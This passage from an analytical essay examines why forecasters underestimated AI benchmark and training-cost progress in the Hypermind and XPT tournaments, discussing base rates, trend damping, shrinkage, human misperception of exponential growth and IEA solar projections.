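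Much of this apparently strong support for base rates comes from the choice of questions. Many of the 38 were about unlikely events that did not happen, which a no-change forecast gets right automatically. Others were about slow-moving quantities, for which a simple trend is hard to beat. On MATH, by contrast, a no-change forecast made in October 2022 would have put the 2024 score at Minerva's 50.3%, more than 35 points too low. The four AI questions in the table make up only about a tenth of the set, so a method could fail badly on all of them and still do well overall.

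The medians of participants' forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, roughly matching a participant at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of forecasts improves accuracy mainly because some people guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel. It cannot remove an error that most of the group shares. On the AI questions, both groups' forecasts were too low on every test, so recruiting more forecasters of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

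### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The superforecasters also gave much lower estimates of long-run danger than the domain experts did. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 6% among the experts. For a catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 9% and 20%. A critic might argue that because the superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, they have probably also underestimated the danger from AI.

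Results on the 38 questions give no general support to this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant.

This is not evidence that the superforecasters were right about the risks either. The 38 questions were a poor test of whose long-run view was better, because people who disagreed about 2100 often made similar forecasts for the next few years. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes a finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI.

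The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the future of AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters' median forecast was 1% and the domain experts' was 9%, although only five experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

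## Did anchoring on historical rates cause the errors?

The two contests give fairly good evidence that the generalists' forecasts were too low by more than chance would explain. Showing that historical rates caused the errors requires knowing how the forecasters got their numbers. It also requires defining "anchoring on the past", because critics use the phrase for three habits that lead to different forecasts.

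Suppose spending rose from $5 million to $10 million last year. A forecaster who anchors on the present level expects it to stay near $10 million, which is a no-change forecast. A forecaster who anchors on the recent rate of change expects it to double again to $20 million, which is trend extrapolation. A forecaster who remembers that fast growth in other fields usually slowed down might predict $14 million, which is trend damping. All three start from past data, but only the two lower forecasts assume the recent trend will weaken.

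The Hypermind forecasters cannot have based their forecasts only on MATH's own history. The best score was 6.9% when the test came out in early 2021 and had not changed by that August, so a no-change forecast and an extrapolation would both have given 6.9% for June 2022. The crowd forecast 12.7% for that date and 52% for 2025. Some entrants may have used a faster rate of progress from other benchmarks, but hardly any explained their forecasts.

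The XPT teams explained their forecasts in written rationales, and the organizers have published extracts on several questions. The most useful extracts here are about the money and computing power that go into AI systems.

### The cost of the largest training run

Bigger and more expensive training runs have generally produced better language models. The XPT organizers asked how much computing power for the largest single AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost would grow 6.4% to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, later extrapolated the historical trend and got 34% to 91% a year. The two ranges do not overlap, though they are not strictly comparable because one is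 a 90% range and the other an 80% range.

One XPT team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. The table compares steady growth from that figure, starting in late 2022, with the superforecasters' medians.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2030 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Growth of 34% a year | $18 million | $104 million | $36 billion |
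| Growth of 91% a year | $37 million | $1.8 billion | About $780 trillion |
| Superforecasters' median | $35 million | About $100 million | About $300 million |

The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is the lower end of the range that *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra, 2023) gives for the medians of superforecasters and experts. The figure for 2050 follows from the doubling time of 8.4 years that *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) calculates from the superforecasters' medians.

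Starting from $10 million, the superforecasters expected growth of roughly 87% a year until 2024, 19% a year until 2030 and 6% a year after that. Their rate for the first two years is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, but they damped the trend heavily after that.

Forecasters had to assume that growth would slow, because at 91% a year, one training run in 2050 would cost several times the world's annual economic output. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also assumed a slowdown in her well-known 2020 model of AI timelines. The model starts from a $1 billion run in 2025 and doubles spending about every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until spending reaches 1% of the largest national economy, a share she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She put the slowdown about 15 years later than the superforecasters did.

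For 2024, the superforecasters' main mistake was starting from too low a cost. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost $43 million, and the XPT comparison also uses a figure of $50 million for August 2022. Both figures are higher than the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, and OpenAI had finished that training run before the tournament closed. If they had started from $43 million, growth of 34% to 91% a year would have given them a forecast of $77 million to $158 million for 2024.

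The forecasters could have allowed for secret projects, even though they could not have looked up the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. The organizers' question covered unreleased models, and Cotra had guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. Multiplying $10 million by two to eight gives $20 million to $80 million, which includes GPT-4's estimated cost. Hadshar found no sign in the rationales that the forecasters had made this adjustment.

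### The reasons for low cost forecasts

The teams' written reasons fit more than one kind of anchor. One team based its lower estimates, including its median, on the present level, describing them as ones that "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". For its higher estimates, the team followed Cotra in expecting fast growth until spending hit a limit, such as a company's budget.

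Other teams considered the trend in computing power and rejected it. In 2018 OpenAI published an influential analysis that found the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. One team calculated that the largest experiment in 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend. GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The same team cited a note by AI Impacts, which studies AI timelines, arguing that the trend could last only a few more years. By 2023 or 2024, a single run would have cost about $200 billion, more than the budgets of the biggest companies.

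Lifland had reasoned similarly in the Hypermind contest a year earlier. He was less confident than the crowd that the fast doubling would continue, because companies would soon reach a limit if they kept increasing their spending at that rate.

These forecasters were right that the trend they knew about no longer held. Later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, much slower than OpenAI's figure but still very fast. People who trusted the old trend had guessed too high. In 2020, for example, Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete an $80 million training run by the end of 2021, which probably had not happened if GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022. The XPT forecasters erred by replacing that overly steep trend with a nearly flat one.

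Many of the other reasons had little to do with historical rates. Meta and Google were cutting costs. Some forecasters thought that companies were showing off and would soon stop wasting money. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size, or thought developers would build AI from many small parts, each cheap to train.

The most technical argument drew on DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that there would not be enough text to train much larger models, and that GPT-4 would probably not be significantly larger than Chinchilla. This inside-view reasoning was up to date and well informed, and it lowered the forecast.

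The experts did not do much better. Their median for 2024 was $60 million, but they expected growth of only 5.7% to 19.5% a year. "Experts" here means specialists of every kind in the tournament, because only five to seven AI experts answered. According to a reader's comment under Cotra's post, which draws on the full tournament report, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. If that is right, the discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate, and the arguments for a slowdown persuaded people who had not initially expected one.

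Companies seldom publish the cost of single training runs, so less is known publicly about runs since GPT-4. Extending Cottier's estimate along the trend gave $61 million for the largest run in 2023, and Cotra predicted that year that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Spending by whole companies has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total covers all of the company's computing, so it cannot be compared directly with the XPT forecasts, but it has been growing about fourfold a year.

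### Efficiency and chip prices

Developers can also get more out of the same amount of computing power. The XPT organizers asked how much less computing power developers would need to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. By May 2019, developers needed 44 times less than AlexNet had used, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

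The rationales show that forecasters who extrapolated the trend ended up above the group's median, while those at or below the median assumed that progress would slow. Some thought that nobody would keep working on the problem, because no one had submitted new entries to OpenAI's public list of results. Others expected researchers to care more about accuracy than efficiency. One team wrote that such fast improvement usually reverts to the mean.

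Another team could not choose between continued exponential growth and stagnation. It wrote, "Base rate thinking does not help much with this question." The team knew the historical rate but not whether it would continue, which a base rate taken only from the series itself cannot show.

The superforecasters predicted a fairly mild slowdown on this question. Their medians imply that efficiency would double every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, a gain of about 13-fold, compared with about 23-fold if the old trend had continued. Cotra had assumed a slower doubling, every two to three and a half years, though she was forecasting efficiency at much more general tasks and had spent little time on the estimate.

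Even the forecasters who extrapolated may have been too cautious. One team extended the 44-fold gain by four years and got 382-fold for the end of 2024. But the 44-fold figure dated from May 2019, more than five and a half years earlier. Over the full period, the same growth rate gives about 900-fold. In December 2022, two months after the tournament closed, Epoch AI published a higher estimate of the historical rate. It was about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), compared with about 1.7-fold for the trend the forecasters had.

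Old data also affected the forecasts of chip prices. The organizers asked for the lowest future price of a given amount of computing speed. Hadshar reports that some forecasters built their base rates on outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the current one. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. The superforecasters' medians implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years, though some teams cited a historical record of tenfold improvement per decade, which is a halving every three years.

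On all three questions, the median forecast was for slower progress than the historical rate that the forecasters had available or that Epoch AI later measured. A forecaster who had continued the trend from an up-to-date starting point would have predicted more growth, so the error was not too much extrapolation from history. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* recommends continuing the trend as the baseline for forecasting computing power and investment, after measuring recent growth and investigating its causes.

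### Is damping just another base rate?

A critic of the base-rate-first method could answer that damping also comes from history. People expect fast growth to slow because it has slowed in so many other fields, which is also why damping often makes forecasts more accurate. On this view, the XPT forecasters did anchor on historical rates, but ones from the wrong reference class.

This is a fair reply, and it probably describes some of them. But the method requires collecting past cases and counting, which is more than a general belief that growth slows. In the published extracts on training cost and efficiency, nobody lists earlier technologies that grew this fast and works out how many years they took to slow. The team that wrote about reversion to the mean gives no cases. The extracts contain a rule of thumb about growth and a good deal of argument about data shortages, budgets and chips.

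Participants also disagreed about how much history to use. On the questions about when advanced AI would arrive, some pointed to the impressive progress of recent years. Hadshar records that others objected that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view. Both sides were reasoning from historical rates, but the longer record gave later dates because it included decades of slow progress.

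The forecasts about climate technology show that these forecasters did not always stay close to the past. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone anchored on what existing machines were capturing could hardly have overestimated the total thirtyfold. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected rapid change in carbon removal and a slowdown in AI, so a fixed habit of staying near the historical rate cannot explain both errors.

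All this evidence comes from forecasts of costs, efficiency and prices, not test scores, and someone who expected growth in spending to slow may have reasoned quite differently about MATH. No published study has sorted the XPT's benchmark rationales by forecasting method, and forecasters' reasoning is even less well documented outside the XPT. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, but that the usual practices and incentives of forecasting cause most of that value to be lost.

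One available rationale for a benchmark forecast is evidence against simple anchoring. An XPT participant forecasting MATH cited the Hypermind crowd's miss as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The participant used the record of earlier forecasts, a kind of base rate, to justify a higher number.

### The timing of Minerva

Some possible causes have nothing to do with how the forecasters used history. The simplest is the timing of Minerva, which Google released on 30 June 2022, the day the Hypermind question resolved, though Cotra dates its publication to the day before. Steinhardt heard from others that the timing was a coincidence.

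If Google had published a day or two later, in July, the best published score on the resolution date would have been about 7%, the same as a year earlier. Google's paper also mentions an earlier result of about 20%, but nobody had published it. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% would then have been slightly too high instead of one of the worst misses in the contest.

This accounts for much of the first-year miss on MATH. It doesn't explain the miss on MMLU, where Chinchilla had set the record three months earlier, or the errors in the forecasts for later years. In 2021 the crowd expected 21% on MATH for June 2023. AI systems reached 69.6%, and would have done so even if Minerva had been delayed by a few weeks.

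A forecaster in 2021 could not have known when a jump would come, but could have allowed for one. When a single paper can raise a record from 7% to 50%, a sensible distribution might put most of its probability near the current score and some far above it. The Hypermind crowd gave almost no probability to scores above 20%.

Minerva's timing affected the XPT as well. The superforecasters made their first-stage forecasts around July 2022. Their 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Taken literally, that forecast gave the record only a 5% chance of rising by five points in more than two years. It is much more likely that most of them had not heard about Minerva and were starting from 6.9%. Steinhardt also says that some may have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were not so low, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva.

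So these superforecasters anchored on an outdated estimate of current performance, as some XPT participants also did with chip prices and training costs. Learning about Minerva improved their forecasts a great deal. By October they gave a 9.3% chance to a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached in 2024, which was in the high eighties. That probability was still too low, so not knowing about Minerva cannot fully explain their error.

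### The platform and the rewards

Hypermind limited how wide a forecaster's distribution could be, so a result near the edge of what someone actually expected could fall far outside their recorded forecast. Lifland estimated about a 40% chance that this happened with his MMLU forecast and about a 10% chance that it happened with his MATH forecast.

A limit on width cannot explain why the medians were low, and it did not affect Samotsvety, whose forecast was also too low. Forecasters also make their distributions too narrow when software doesn't force them to. On Metaculus, where Lifland had more freedom, *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* shows that too many results fell among the values he had considered least likely. He concluded that the tails of his distributions were, on average, too short.

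One participant remembered that Hypermind showed each benchmark's current score on the question page, and suspected that this lowered uninformed forecasters' predictions. If so, the platform encouraged anchoring on that score. That would fit the small gains the crowd expected on MATH and MMLU in the first year. It fits poorly with adversarial CIFAR-10, where the crowd expected more improvement than occurred, and with the 45-point gain it forecast on MATH by 2025.

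Stale forecasts from 2021, the other problem this participant suspected, cannot have been very common on MATH. The crowd's median for June 2023 rose from 21% to 64.1% after Minerva, which could not have happened if most forecasts had stayed the same. Stale forecasts could have caused more error on MMLU. They did not affect the results for June 2022, because everyone made those forecasts within a few weeks of each other in 2021.

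Low rewards may have made the Hypermind crowd careless, but the well-paid Samotsvety forecasters and the XPT participants, who had four months to work, also guessed too low. With more effort, the superforecasters might have heard the news about Minerva sooner, but they still would not have known what GPT-4 cost.

### What AI researchers expected

If base rates had been the main problem, people who knew the technology and had no training in forecasting should have been less surprised than the forecasters. Many of them, including Steinhardt, were just as surprised.

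Surveys give better evidence than recollections because respondents answer before the event. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. Cotra's post describes the 2016 answers as reasonably well calibrated overall, though the researchers expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language. For example, they expected AI to be able to write simple sorting programs in Python in about 2026, but it could do so in 2021.

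The 2022 survey took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT, around the time Minerva and Chinchilla appeared. The researchers still expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. AI could do both within months. Cotra has also continued to guess too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that her January 2026 forecasts of how well AI would do at software engineering that year already seemed to her much too conservative by early March.

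These errors suggest that generalists and specialists shared a false belief about language models, most likely about how much the models would gain from more computing power and better training. A shared belief would explain why both groups were wrong in the same direction, but not why the XPT's superforecasters gave lower probabilities than its AI experts on all four AI questions. That difference must have another cause, such as habit, missed news or lack of knowledge.

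On MATH, some people may also have overestimated how hard the test was. Matthew Barnett, who had written a Metaculus question about it, looked through the problems and concluded that many, perhaps most, needed only routine calculation. In a comment on Cotra's post, he suggested that the students' scores of 40% to 90% might reflect the one-hour limit and the ban on calculators more than the difficulty of the mathematics. Lifland and Steinhardt had both called the problems very hard. Such a misjudgment, which is unrelated to historical rates, could help explain why the crowd's forecast missed by so much more on MATH than on MMLU.

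The forecasts for June 2023 come closest to a test of different methods with the same information. Steinhardt published his in July 2022, about a month before the Hypermind forecasts closed, so the crowd knew at least as much as he did. He looked at trends but also listed specific improvements that developers could make, such as larger models and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU, the result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast and far outside the crowd's distribution. He had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, and GPT-4 was such an improvement.

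With his list, he could easily imagine a gain of 14 points on MATH, but AI systems gained 19. He had forgotten that developers would train new models on more data as well as make them larger. The result was still at the 41st percentile of his distribution, but he thought the crowd's narrower forecast was better than his. His approach was therefore clearly better on MMLU and slightly worse on MATH. He also used trends, so even his successful MMLU forecast was not clearly made without historical rates.

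## What happens to base-rate forecasts when growth speeds up

The fifth and most general premise in the case against base rates is that forecasters who start from historical rates will predict too little wherever progress accelerates, whether in AI, solar panels or an epidemic. This could be true even if the Hypermind and XPT forecasters got their numbers in some other way. Part of the premise follows from algebra, since a forecaster who never adjusts the historical rate will predict too little if growth speeds up. The rest depends on how often growth speeds up and whether anyone can tell beforehand.

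### The size of the shortfall

Suppose a score is rising by v points a year, and this yearly gain grows by a points every year. A forecaster measures the average yearly gain over the past w years and projects it h years ahead.

Over the past w years, the rate climbed steadily from v − a·w to v, so it averaged v − a·w/2. The forecaster therefore expects a total gain of h·(v − a·w/2). Over the next h years the rate climbs from v to v + a·h, so the score actually gains h·(v + a·h/2). The difference between the two is the error:

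shortfall = a·h·(h + w)/2

Someone who makes a no-change forecast misses the entire gain:

shortfall = v·h + a·h²/2

If a score is now rising at 10 points a year, and that rate grows steadily by 2 points each year, the score gained an average of 6 points a year over the past four years. A forecaster who uses that average expects 18 more points in three years, but the score gains 39, so the forecast is 21 points short. A no-change forecast is 39 points short, so using even an outdated rate is much better than assuming no change. A forecaster who projects the current rate of 10 points a year falls only 9 points short.

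The present rate, v, does not appear in the first formula, so the average past rate gives an exact forecast even for a score that rises very fast, as long as the rise is steady. The error also grows quickly as the horizon lengthens. In the example, doubling the horizon from three years to six raises the shortfall from 21 points to 60.

Looking back over a shorter period reduces the shortfall, because w is smaller. A forecaster who used only last year's gain would be 12 points short after three years instead of 21. But short records are noisy. If luck adds 2 points to the latest score, it adds half a point to a yearly rate measured over four years and 2 points to one measured over a single year. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, recommend using the longest relevant record, because forecasters who pick the starting year can influence the answer. They cite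 a study in which extrapolating from 5 years of data predicted a rise in fertility, while using 30 years predicted a fall.

Both formulas describe a forecaster who stops at the starting figure, but in the base-rate-first method the forecaster then adjusts that figure. In the example, the score rose 4 points a year in the first half of the four-year record and 8 points a year in the second half, so a forecaster could calculate the acceleration and add it to the forecast. This is harder with real data, because estimating acceleration means subtracting one change in score from another, and small errors in the scores distort the result badly.

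### An S-curve, as an illustration

Test scores cannot accelerate forever, because they cannot pass 100%. Progress may instead follow an S-curve, which is slow near the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. One simple way to draw such a curve uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 6.9% has odds of 6.9 to 93.1, or 0.074, and log-odds of −2.6. If the log-odds rise by 1.3 a year, the odds multiply by about 3.7 each year.

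These numbers are only an illustration. They start from the first record on MATH, but the real scores did not follow this curve.

On the curve, the score was 2.0% a year before it reached 6.9%. A forecaster who takes that gain of 4.9 points as the base rate and adds it every year predicts 26.5% after four years, when the score is really 93%. Forecasting only one year at a time, always by repeating the latest gain, produces smaller errors:

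| Year | Score on the curve | Forecast from the previous year's gain | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4% | 11.8% | 9.6 too low |
| 2 | 49.9% | 35.9% | 14 too low |
| 3 | 78.5% | 78.5% | None |
| 4 | 93.1% | 107.1% | 14 too high |
| 5 | 98.0% | 107.6% | 9.6 too high |

A forecaster who always adds the previous year's gain predicts scores that are too low in the first half of the curve's rise and too high in the second. For example, after the score rises from 78.5% to 93.1%, adding another 14.5 points gives an impossible score of more than 100%, while the curve rises only 5 points that year.

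The real MATH scores show a similar reversal. Between August 2021 and June 2022, the record rose by 43.4 points to Minerva's 50.3%. Adding the same gain again would have given a forecast of 93.7% for June 2023. That would have been 24 points above the actual record of 69.6%, a year after nearly everyone had guessed too low.

### Acceleration depends on the unit

On the illustrative curve, the yearly gain in points rises from 4.9 to 14.5 to 28.6 and then shrinks. The gain in log-odds is 1.3 every year, so the same progress plotted in log-odds is a straight line.

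The choice of which growth measure to hold constant matters most when the record is short. Someone who knows only the first two annual scores, 2.0% and 6.9%, could assume a steady gain in points and forecast 26.5% after four more years. Assuming that the score multiplies by 3.5 each year gives 84% after two years and an impossible 292% after three. A steady gain in log-odds gives 93% after four. All three forecasts extend the same single year of history, so telling a forecaster to "start from the historical rate" doesn't settle which of them to make.

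In its 2021 forecasts, the Hypermind crowd expected the gain on MATH, measured in points, to grow each year. In log-odds, the forecasts rose by between 0.5 and 0.9 a year, so the crowd in effect expected the odds to roughly double annually. The shape was sensible, but the forecast failed because the slope was far too shallow, which the argument about acceleration in points does not explain.

In computer chess, a well-chosen unit made forecasting easy. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, correctly predicting that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (recounted in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020). Chess uses Elo ratings, which work much like log-odds. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 at any level of play. A program 800 points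 behind Kasparov could expect about 1% of the points in a match, one 400 behind could expect 9%, and an equal one 50%. Match results against the champion would therefore have barely changed for years and then risen suddenly, while the ratings climbed steadily.

The chess prediction covered only two years, though. In hindsight, a forecaster can also find a unit that makes almost any past trend look straight. The forecaster needs a reason to expect the line to stay straight, and three decades of steady chess ratings were a much better reason than MATH's few months of history.

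### Why a cautious forecast can be the best one

In all these examples the true growth pattern was known, but real forecasters have a record that mixes lasting growth with luck, and they cannot tell the two apart.

Suppose the true growth rates of a class of similar series vary around an average with variance S, the signal. Chance adds an error with variance N, the noise, to each rate the forecaster measures. The forecaster gives weight k to the series' own measured rate and weight 1 − k to the class average. The expected squared error is then

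k²·N + (1 − k)²·S

This is smallest when k = S/(S + N), the share of the variance in measured rates that is signal. Statisticians call the procedure shrinkage because it pulls unusual estimates towards the average.

For example, suppose the class average is 5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 3 for the true rates and 4 for the noise. The variances are 9 and 16, so k is 9/25, or 36%. If a series has been gaining 15 points a year, the best forecast is 5 + 0.36 × 10, or 8.6 points. This rule's mean squared error across the class is 5.8, compared with 16 for forecasting from each series' own record alone and 9 for always predicting 5.

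Starting from a base rate produces predictable errors on the fastest- and slowest-growing series. A series that truly grows by 12 points a year will get an average forecast of about 7.5, because the forecaster cannot tell it from a slower series that had a lucky run. A series that truly shrinks by 2 points a year will get a forecast of about +2.5. The forecaster with the smallest overall error therefore regularly underpredicts the fastest growers, and someone who later looks only at those will see a bias.

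Heavy damping is not always justified. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, the weight on the series' own record would rise to 90% and the forecast to 14 points. The reference class also has to be relevant. Shrinking a forecast about language models towards the average growth of department-store sales does not improve it.

### What the forecasting competitions found

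Business forecasters use a closely related technique, the damped trend. Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie developed it in the 1980s, when Gardner was trying to stop the US Navy from overestimating its need for spare parts. The method multiplies the current trend by a number between 0 and 1 at each forecast step. With a trend of 10 units a year and a damping number of 0.9, the forecast gains are 9 units, then 8.1, then 7.3. The total gain never exceeds 90 units, or 10 units if the damping number is 0.5. Software chooses the number that best fits the past data, so a strong, clean trend gets hardly any damping.

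Researchers have tested damping in the M competitions, which compare forecasting methods on large collections of real data, mostly economic and commercial. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) reports that damping made longer-range forecasts more accurate across the 1,001 series of the first competition, and that the 3,003 series of the third confirmed the result. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015), Gardner, who invented the method, calls it the most accurate single extrapolation method on average. He knows of only one study in which another method beat it, and that method amounts to halving the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, which is also a form of damping.

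When Gardner and McKenzie used software to fit the method to the third competition's data, the fitted method damped the trend to some degree in 84% of the series and continued it at full strength in only about 12%. In about half of the damped series, almost no trend remained.

Armstrong and colleagues reviewed eight papers and found that damping cut forecast errors by 12% on average and improved accuracy in all but one paper. An earlier review by Armstrong put the gain at about 4.6%. So the benefit is fairly reliable but modest, and nearly all of it comes from comparisons with straight-line trends.

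Armstrong and colleagues write that they first defined a conservative forecast as one that predicts little change, but dropped that definition because such a forecast is not conservative when accumulated knowledge points to a large change. Their main example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. It had lasted more than half a century for reasons that seemed likely to persist, so a forecaster would need strong evidence before assuming it would weaken. They also advise against damping a trend forecast when someone is about to introduce a much better product.

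An AI forecaster in 2022 could have used that exception for the growth in computing power, but applying it takes a lot of judgment. The same article calls the UN climate panel's global warming forecasts invalid because they break 72 forecasting principles, even though the cause of the warming is well understood. People who agree on the rule can evidently disagree about when a trend has "well-supported" causes.

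Another of their guidelines, which applies directly to MATH, is to damp the trend and average it with the trends of similar series when the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. MATH had less than a year of history in August 2021, and the contest asked about the next four years. The evidence for the guideline is a single comparison, in which forecasters with 13 weeks of sales data for new drugs cut their errors by 43% by using the growth of similar products. Gardner considers the guideline too cautious and warns that damping can produce forecasts that are too low for strongly trending series. He regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, often with little relevant history and strong reasons to expect growth.

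The closest thing to evidence on accelerating technologies comes from Steven Schnaars, whom Gardner quotes. Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets, and found that most were too high. He advised particular suspicion of forecasts based on accelerating growth because "in the past they have led to the largest errors." On MATH, by contrast, forecasts were too low. But the title of Schnaars's book, *Megamistakes*, suggests that he was looking for errors, and many of the published predictions about new products probably came from people who hoped to sell them.

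### How people extrapolate growth

Forecasters can choose to damp trends statistically, but people also do it without meaning to. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers that grew exponentially. About 90% gave answers below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it, according to Teichman and Zamir (2022).

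In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) summarize the pattern in a formula. When a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by α·e^(β·b). The constant α varies between individuals but is often near 1. For most people β is about 0.2 when they see numbers and 0.04 when they see a graph, so they account for only a small part of the growth. For example, if a yearly index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 22,026 five years later, but a person with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 would predict about 400.

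People do much better with the same series in reverse. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling numbers and told them to assume nothing would stop the trend, the best quarter answered correctly, and the typical β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. Extra data does not help in the same way, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential curves. A logarithmic scale reduced the error.

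Harvey and Reimers found evidence against anchoring, an explanation for underprediction that would suit the critics of base rates. Anchoring means that people start from the last number and adjust too little. In their first experiment, they analysed data from 662 people, who each saw 20 graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and predicted the next eight. People predicted too little on steeply rising curves but too much on the flattest ones, which could not happen if they were only adjusting too little from the last point. Noisier data made both errors larger.

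People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve when the other curves in their set were steeper. The second experiment, with straight lines and cash-like rewards for accuracy, produced the same pattern. In the third, each person saw only one graph and the errors still appeared, so people must have brought expectations with them. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people have learned how fast things usually grow and shift their forecasts for unusual trends towards that rate. They point out that populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies commonly follow S-curves, so someone who expects fast growth to slow will often be right.

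This is very close to applying the shrinkage formula by intuition. The people in these experiments used a base rate taken from everything they had experienced, and they went wrong when the curve in front of them was unlike most others. These results don't directly explain the superforecasters' errors, because skilled forecasters can calculate, as the XPT team did when it extended a 44-fold efficiency gain to 382-fold. Both groups may have expected growth to slow, but for the superforecasters this was often a considered opinion supported by reasons.

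### Official projections of solar power

Forecasts of solar power are the standard example of experts repeatedly underestimating an accelerating technology. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the agency's main scenario kept yearly installations of solar panels at about their current level. Installations grew each year, and the agency raised its starting point to match but again projected almost no further growth in yearly installations.

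The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts became outdated quickly. In early 2016 the agency projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). In 2018 it expected yearly additions to decline steadily to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2021 the industry had installed about 135 gigawatts in a single year.

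Units matter here too, because a forecast of flat yearly installations is a no-change forecast of the rate but also a trend extrapolation of total capacity, which keeps rising by the same amount each year. If installations are growing, the first formula applies with a very small w, and the shortfall increases with the square of the horizon. The agency could update its starting point every year and still forecast too low every year, because it never projected the growth in installations.

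Private analysts made similar errors. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 gigawatts of solar installations in 2021, and later raised the range to 160 to 209. It also reports that in 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations not to exceed 125 gigawatts before 2025. Evans (2021) reports in *‘Exceptional new normal’* that the IEA raised its own forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in May 2021, only six months after its previous forecast.

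*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that most professional forecasts assumed solar growth would slow because sunlight is intermittent and electricity is hard to store, although production had been growing by about 32% a year on a logarithmic scale. XPT forecasters similarly argued that growth in AI spending would soon reach a real obstacle. The IEA presents its scenarios as the results of particular policies, not as predictions, so some of the gap arose because governments later adopted stronger policies.

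But continuing the exponential trend also gave poor results. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) calculated that if solar energy kept growing at its historical rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. In the mid-2020s it supplied only a few per cent. The paper presented the figure as an extrapolation, not a forecast, and warned that production tends to depart from exponential growth in a way that costs do not. Still, a forecaster in 2015 who trusted the curve completely, for fear of repeating the IEA's mistake, would have overestimated solar's share several-fold. The actual outcome fell between a flat line and an unbroken exponential, as a damped forecast would.

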